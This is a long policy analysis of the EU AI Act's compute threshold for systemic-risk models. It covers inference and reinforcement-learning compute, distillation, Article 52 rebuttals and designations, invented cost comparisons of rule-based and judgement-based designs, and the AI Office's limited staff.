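Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they tend to do better the longer they work. This uses more inference compute, the compute for running a model. Ord proposes a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. Scaling inference by 10,000, or four tenfold steps, would then be worth 2.8 tenfold steps of training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform almost like one trained with 10^27. By the same rule, DeepSeek-V3 would need only about five times its normal inference to perform like a model at the European threshold.

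The rule has limits. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping once the user has added a certain amount of compute, though developers are quickly raising that amount. Longer reasoning also helps most when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It should therefore add more to the risk of cyberattacks, where an attacker can run the code to see whether it works, than to the risk of biological weapons, where testing requires a laboratory.

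Computing power also limits how many people can use a model at its best. If each answer takes 100 times as much computing power, the same chips produce a hundredth as many answers. This limit is weakening. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power of the chips had grown 2.6 times.

The EU's count leaves out this compute. Recital 111 of the AI Act covers activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", and a customer's long-running request comes afterwards. Ansari's September 2026 review compared the Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none attaches a duty to inference. The thresholds in California, New York and South Korea also count only the compute used to build the model.

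Ord considers adding inference compute to the count but sees a serious problem. The same model would be above the threshold for a customer who lets it reason for a day and below it for one who wants a quick answer, so the law would classify uses instead of models. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would have covered DeepSeek-R1, but someone would have to decide which models had received that kind of training, making the rule less clear-cut.

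### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. The EU counts the compute used to update the parameters. It almost certainly also counts the compute used to generate the attempts, since the European Commission (2025) wants providers to include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The EU doesn't count the compute used to train the models that do the scoring.

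The threshold missed reinforcement learning because the first large gains took little compute, not because of a gap in the rules. If a developer increased the compute it used for reinforcement learning ten-thousandfold, from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP, it would still use only a tenth of the European threshold on it.

Developers may be running out of gains that take so little compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. For the developer in the example, another step of the same size would take 10^28 FLOP. That is a thousand times the European threshold, so any compute count would put the model over it.

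Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind this estimate are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. It also points out that such training can teach a model tasks it previously could not do with any amount of inference. If Epoch AI is right, developers may keep making large gains with little compute for some time.

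### Learning from another model

A developer can save most of the training compute by distilling a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The EU doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

Leaving out the teacher's compute keeps some capable small models out of the top tier, but counting it would make the rule far too broad. A student's project that spent 10^20 FLOP imitating a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then be in the top tier, along with thousands of small models built for phones and call centres.

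Synthetic data raise a similar issue, because a model trained on another model's answers learns from that model indirectly. The EU's rule of counting the compute behind non-public data is easy to apply when a developer generates the data itself, but harder when it buys answers from a rival's chat service. To work out the compute, the developer would need to know how many parameters the rival's model uses, which the rival usually keeps secret.

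The public-data exception also lets a developer lower its counted compute by publishing its training data. Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^24 FLOP generating data and 8 × 10^24 training on them. If it keeps the data private, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the model is presumed to be in the top tier. If it publishes the data, only the 8 × 10^24 counts, which is below the threshold. Few companies are likely to publish just to avoid the threshold, because that would also give competitors the data, but a developer that publishes for other reasons still gets the lower count.

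### Merging and fine-tuning

Developers can also merge several trained models into one, for example by averaging their parameters. The EU counts the compute used for every model in the merger, which can overstate the merged model's capability. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which crosses the 10^25 threshold even if the merged model is hardly better than either original. The guidelines do not explain how to count a base model that both originals share. If the base took 5 × 10^24 and each version added 1 × 10^24, the total is 7 × 10^24 when the base counts once and 1.2 × 10^25 when it counts twice. Counting it once makes more sense, since the developer performed that computation only once.

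Under the one-third rule, a business can make a strong open-weight model much better at one dangerous task with a modest amount of specialised training, without taking on any duties as a model provider.

Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways to get frontier abilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it, and using far more inference than usual. On paper, the EU's rules cover reused components and enlarged models, because providers must count the compute behind any existing parameters they build on. The rules partly cover fine-tuning. Extra inference is the only method that needs no additional training compute, and the only one that the EU's count misses completely.

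### Other things a law could measure

If compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, legislators need to know whether another measure would be better. A good measure would be known before training, because some duties apply then. It would also be checkable by outsiders, hard for companies to manipulate, and closely related to the harm the law is meant to prevent.

| Measure | Known in advance? | Checkable? | Hard to game? | Close to risk? |
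|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly, from chip and power records | Partly | Loosely, and less so over time |
| Benchmark scores | Only as a forecast | Yes, by repeating the test | No | Yes, for the skills tested |
| Number of users | No | Only for models the provider hosts | Partly | For harms that grow with use |
| Development cost | Roughly | Yes, from audited accounts | Partly | Loosely |
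| Inference compute | No | Only on monitored servers | No | Depends on the task |

Training compute is easier to check in principle than in practice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own reported figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. Better checks are within reach, since software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though on machines whose users were not trying to hide anything.

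Benchmark scores are the most direct evidence of ability, but a developer can push them up to look good or keep them down to stay out of a tier. Because tests also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reject benchmarks as the main trigger. They prefer compute, which regulators can measure before a dangerous ability appears. They want a global mechanism for pausing AI development, so they have reason to favour a measure that works early.

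User numbers suit a law about misinformation or dependence on chatbots, but they are no guide to the danger from a single skilled attacker.

Development cost includes spending on training data, which a FLOP count misses. According to Epoch AI, much of the recent progress probably comes from better training data, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. But a cost threshold is hard to set. Anthropic's chief executive put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, and DeepSeek put V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. New York's abandoned threshold of $100 million in compute costs would have missed both models if it had counted only those runs. A much lower threshold would cover many ordinary companies, and a broader definition of cost would bring back the arguments over which research counts.

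Counting inference compute would not close the gap that Ord describes, because the amounts are too small to single out. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes a 1,000-token answer. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. If a user uses 10,000 times as much on one hard problem, the total is 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about 47 minutes of work for a single H100. That is about seven million times less than the European training threshold, so any limit low enough to catch it would also cover a vast number of harmless requests.

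A regulator could instead look at what people use the model for. Ansari's review covers twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. They work when the company hosting the model cooperates, but none is adequate against a hostile state that runs the model itself. Reading customers' requests would also intrude on their privacy far more than auditing a training run does. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference might need large clusters of chips, which governments could watch. Thousands of AI agents working at once may need such clusters, but one person using a model on a single hard problem does not.

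Compute and cost are the only measures available while a company is still planning a model, and neither would have flagged DeepSeek-V3. A benchmark would have flagged it on the day of its release, but by then anyone could download it.

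## Mixed designs that combine a number with judgement

A company can check whether a model will exceed a compute threshold before training it, but only tests of the finished model can show whether it was classified correctly. A law can use both by classifying models by the threshold unless someone shows that the result is wrong. The EU AI Act does this for its top tier of models in Articles 51 and 52.

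### Arguing a model out of the tier

Suppose a telecoms company plans a language model and estimates that training will take 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that the model belongs in the top tier, so the company has two weeks to notify the European Commission. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company made it.

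The company may use the same notice to argue that its model does not present systemic risks. *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, allows this only "exceptionally" and requires well-supported arguments. Because training has not started, the company has no test results, but it can offer forecasts, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller trial runs, and describe the model's design and data. The company bears the burden of proof, and the Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

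The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the line. This model exceeds it threefold, but Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is about fifteen times this model's figure. The comparison with Grok-3 should matter more, because the tier is for models that match the most advanced ones of the day, and the guidelines say that this level will rise over time.

Promising safeguards would not take the model out of the tier. If the company said its filters would block every dangerous request, the Commission would treat the filters as a way to manage the risk.

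A company that notifies the Commission and argues that its model does not belong in the tier must still evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft while it waits for an answer. Article 52 sets no deadline for that answer. If the Commission intends to refuse, the company can first comment on a draft decision. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day the company learns of the decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still bring the model back into the tier later.

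### Bringing a model in from below

The Commission can designate a model in two situations. The first is when a model crosses the threshold and its provider doesn't notify the Commission. The provider's duties then count from the day the model qualified, and the provider may face a fine. The second is when a model is below the threshold but its abilities or reach are equivalent to those of the top models under the criteria in Annex XIII. In that case, the provider's duties start when the Commission informs it.

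A provider designated for equivalent abilities or reach must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider. The request must give reasons that have arisen since the decision, and if the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months. A provider that replaces its model after a year therefore has one realistic chance to have the designation reconsidered.

The Commission may also change the 10^25 figure for everyone by delegated act, or add benchmarks alongside it. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three.

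The guidelines use the same idea on a smaller scale. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models as a rebuttable presumption. The one-third threshold for modified models is also only indicative. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a modification below the threshold could count in principle. Neither threshold comes with a procedure like Article 52's, and companies normally assess themselves against both.

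### What the public can see so far

In early December 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and maintain a list of systemic-risk models, but it does not appear to have published one, and no rebuttal or designation had become public. Providers have had to notify the Commission of models above the threshold since August 2025. Epoch AI counts dozens of such models, so the Commission has probably received many notices, but outsiders don't know how many, or whether any company has persuaded it that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

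On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent out its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties, so the Office has a working idea of who is in that tier. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the requests went to more than 30 providers, most of which were not yet in informal contact with the Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients when she spoke to Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

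In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Only providers of systemic-risk models must file one, which suggests that OpenAI places at least one of its models in that tier, though a company could also report voluntarily.

The EU's Digital Services Act also combines a number with an official decision, but the decision is public. When a service passes the law's threshold for monthly users, the Commission formally designates it by name. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law. The public can therefore find out that ChatGPT has the heavier duties under the Digital Services Act, but can't look up which tier the models behind it fall into under the AI Act.

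The European Commission's plans put the numerical threshold ahead of the criteria that require judgement. The Commission had promised, in a question-and-answer page, to clarify how it would classify models, with help from its research centre. But in February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved the systemic-risk criteria down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Procedural rules for enforcing the model duties came first. The resulting regulation, available on EUR-Lex, sets out how the Commission must hear a provider before fining it. Companies now know more about how the Commission would fine them than about how it would weigh the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

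### Changing the list of high-risk uses

The Commission can add a use to Annex III by delegated act under Article 7 if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It must consider eleven factors, including how widely people use such systems, whether the people affected can opt out, whether a bad outcome is reversible, and whether other EU law already offers a remedy.

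Annex III of the EU AI Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The Commission could probably add home insurance, because the annex already includes essential services as an area. It could not add a social feed that distresses its readers, because no area covers it. Only the Parliament and the Council could add that.

Removing a use is harder. The use must no longer pose a significant risk, and deleting it must not reduce the overall level of protection. Almost any deletion leaves someone less protected, so the second condition is difficult to meet unless another law now provides that protection.

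| | Top model tier | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Usual way in | More than 10^25 FLOP | A use listed in Annex III |
| One product's way out | The provider persuades the Commission, and the duties apply meanwhile | The provider applies Article 6(3) itself and documents its reasons |
| One product's way in from outside the line | Designation by the Commission | None, until the list changes |
| Changing the line for everyone | Delegated act, in either direction | Delegated act, within eight areas, with a stricter test for removal |

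The stricter exemption process applies to the model tier, which covers a few dozen models whose providers can afford lawyers. The looser one applies to a far larger number of hiring, credit and education systems. This is practical, because the Commission could not read thousands of arguments in advance, but it means that officials see exemptions for models before they take effect and most exemptions for uses only if someone later asks.

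### Five systems under four designs

The five invented systems below show the mistakes each design makes when used alone. Each system comes from a smaller company, one that spends less than $1 billion a year on AI research.

- **Weak large model:** the telecoms company's model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on poor data, turns out to be mediocre at everything.
- **Distilled model:** a start-up uses another company's model to teach its own, which takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and comes close to the best models.
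- **Fine-tune:** a security firm takes an open-weight model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP and spends 2 × 10^24 more on making it as good as any at breaking into networks.
- **Assistant:** a software company sells a chat assistant for any task, with no exclusions, and a hotel uses it to rank applicants. The model behind it is small and ordinary.
- **Shift planner:** the café software predicts staff numbers from the weather. Its manual also offers to rank baristas by speed, but no café has switched that on.

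The compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP, with the EU's one-third rule. The capability standard covers models that come close to the best in a dangerous field. The list of uses is Annex III, as interpreted in the Commission's draft guidelines. The developer threshold is $1 billion in research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan give as an example figure.

| System | Deserves coverage? | Compute line | Capability standard | Use list | Developer line |
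|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak large model | No | Wrongly covered | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Distilled model | Yes | Missed | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Fine-tune | Yes | Missed | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Assistant | Yes | Missed | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| Shift planner | No | Left out | Left out | Wrongly covered | Left out |

The compute line gets four of the five cases wrong, partly because they were chosen to be hard. In a random sample, most models would be harmless and far below 10^25, and the line would classify them correctly with almost no effort. The fine-tune is the hardest case to fix with another number. It used 2 × 10^24, which is below its limit of about 3.3 × 10^24 under the one-third rule. If the law instead added the compute from the original training, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 would put the firm above the line, but a hobbyist who fine-tuned the same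 model over a weekend would also be above it.

The capability standard makes only one mistake in the table because the table assumes that somebody tests every model and measures it correctly. A tester who gave up after ten attempts could easily miss the fine-tune's new skill. The AI Act's definition is also narrower than the standard in the table, so the start-up could argue that its model only comes close to the most advanced ones.

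Neither model-based design covers the assistant, because its model is ordinary. If a frontier laboratory had made the model, the compute line and the developer line would both cover the laboratory, but that would hardly help the hotel's applicants, because duties to test for help with pathogens and to guard against theft do not show whether a ranking is fair.

The developer line misses all three systems that deserve coverage, because small companies made them. It would probably cover the laboratory whose model the start-up imitated, and it is better suited to dangers inside that laboratory than to anything in the table.

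The results improve under the whole AI Act, with its exceptions. The telecoms company can argue for an exemption once it has poor scores. The Commission can designate the distilled model if it learns how good the model is. Designation might be unnecessary if the start-up had distilled its own top-tier model, because under the guidelines such distillation apparently counts as part of the same model's life. The draft guidelines cover the assistant, and the planner's maker can avoid coverage by deleting a paragraph from the manual. The fine-tune remains the most doubtful case, since the Commission would first have to decide that a modification below its own indicative threshold was significant.

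### What the mistakes cost

Legislators choosing between a rule and a standard need to know how much each kind of mistake costs. The figures here are invented. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems deserve coverage. A rule costs €1,000 per system to apply, wrongly covers 80 systems and misses 30. A standard costs €50,000 per system to apply, wrongly covers 35 and misses 15. Each wrongly covered system wastes €200,000.

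The third column adds a mixed design. The rule first sorts all 1,000 systems and puts 150 above the line, 70 correctly and 80 wrongly. Officials then apply the standard to those 150 and to another 100 below the line that look suspect because of complaints or test scores. Assume that those 100 include 20 of the 30 systems the rule missed, and that the officials are as accurate as before, missing 15% of the systems that deserve coverage and wrongly covering about 4% of the others.

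| | Rule | Standard | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of deciding | €1 million | €50 million | €13.5 million |
| Systems wrongly covered | 80 | 35 | about 6 |
| Cost of wrong coverage | €16 million | €7 million | €1.2 million |
| Total before missed systems | €17 million | €57 million | €14.7 million |
| Systems missed | 30 | 15 | 23.5 on average |

Before counting missed systems, the rule is €40 million cheaper than the standard. But it misses 15 more systems, so the standard has the lower total cost once each missed system does more than €40 million ÷ 15, or about €2.7 million, of harm. If each missed hiring tool does €1 million of harm, the rule costs €47 million in total and the standard €72 million. If each missed model does €20 million of harm by helping attackers shut down hospital networks, the rule costs €617 million and the standard €357 million.

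The mixed design is cheaper than the rule whatever a missed system costs, because it has a lower fixed cost and misses fewer systems. It is also cheaper than the standard until a missed system costs about €5 million. Above that, examining every system is cheaper.

This good result depends on the officials being well informed. Of the 23.5 missed systems, the rule had correctly covered 10.5 before the officials released them by mistake, but finding 17 others below the line more than makes up for that. If the officials picked the 100 at random, they would find only about three, and the mixed design would miss 37 or 38 systems, more than the rule alone. A power to release systems can therefore make a law worse at catching dangerous cases if officials lack good information about the ones below the line. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has at least opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers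 and companies that build on other firms' models.

The standard's advantage also depends on officials applying it carefully. If they rushed and missed 25 systems instead of 15, the standard would be better than the rule only if each missed system cost more than €8 million.

### Negotiated exemptions

Critics of discretion worry that large companies will negotiate their way out of the rules. Article 52 gives companies a chance to do so, since a rebuttal is an exchange between one company and the Commission. The Commission must explain its decision to the provider, but Article 52 does not require it to publish the reasons. The public list can also leave out confidential information. If a well-known model were missing from the list, outsiders could not tell whether it was below the threshold, had received an exemption, or had been left out as confidential.

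The company also chooses much of the evidence. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers still partly decide, through their own criteria, what "frontier" means and when an evaluation is conclusive. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. In a rebuttal, the taxonomy would let outsiders see which benchmarks the telecoms company used to show that its model was weak, and which it left out.

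Bargaining is already part of enforcement. Cornelißen explains that before the Commission orders a provider to reduce a risk, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. That is sensible when the aim is to fix a problem quickly. The classification rules are stricter, because a provider cannot gain an exemption by promising safeguards. This is probably the procedure's best protection against favouritism, though officials could still accept weak benchmark evidence from a company they would like to please.

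### Slow updates

A review of the threshold was a priority in February 2026, but ten months later the number had not changed. The formal procedure only partly explains the delay. The Parliament and the Council have at most six months to object to a delegated act, and the Commission took only about three months to consult on the test for general-purpose models in its guidelines and raise that figure. Even ordinary legislation can be quick. The Digital Omnibus, for example, took about eight months from proposal to entry into force.

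Political reluctance explains more. Uuk summarises New York Times reporting that fears about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation, and that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate more firmly. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Omnibus largely cosmetic and says that Brussels only gained time. She thinks the high-risk rules were excessive before the delay and still are. A company's lawyer and a safety campaigner would disagree about which way to move the boundary, but both have reason to complain that it hasn't moved.

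Leaving the threshold unchanged also increases the staff time needed for the judgement part. Of the roughly 77 models that forecasters expect above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, about 53 will be below 10^26. These models are falling further behind the frontier, which gives their providers stronger grounds for a rebuttal. If providers sought rebuttals for half of them, and each case took three people five weeks, the AI Office would need about nine person-years to respond.

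### Too few people to use the powers

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, and the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September. Testing each of the 77 models once would take about 26 person-years, or roughly 70% of the evaluation unit's annual staff time. The same people also have to follow up incident reports and read the answers from more than 30 providers.

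The Office's powers are still useful with a small staff, because others can do some of the work. The scientific panel can send alerts, the provider has to supply the evidence for a rebuttal, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI since September. These arrangements help most with well-known models, which the Office would have examined anyway. They help less with the distilled model from an unknown start-up, because somebody has to notice it first. Examining 100 such models below the threshold, as the officials in the invented example do, would take another 33 person-years, which is almost a year's work for the whole evaluation unit.
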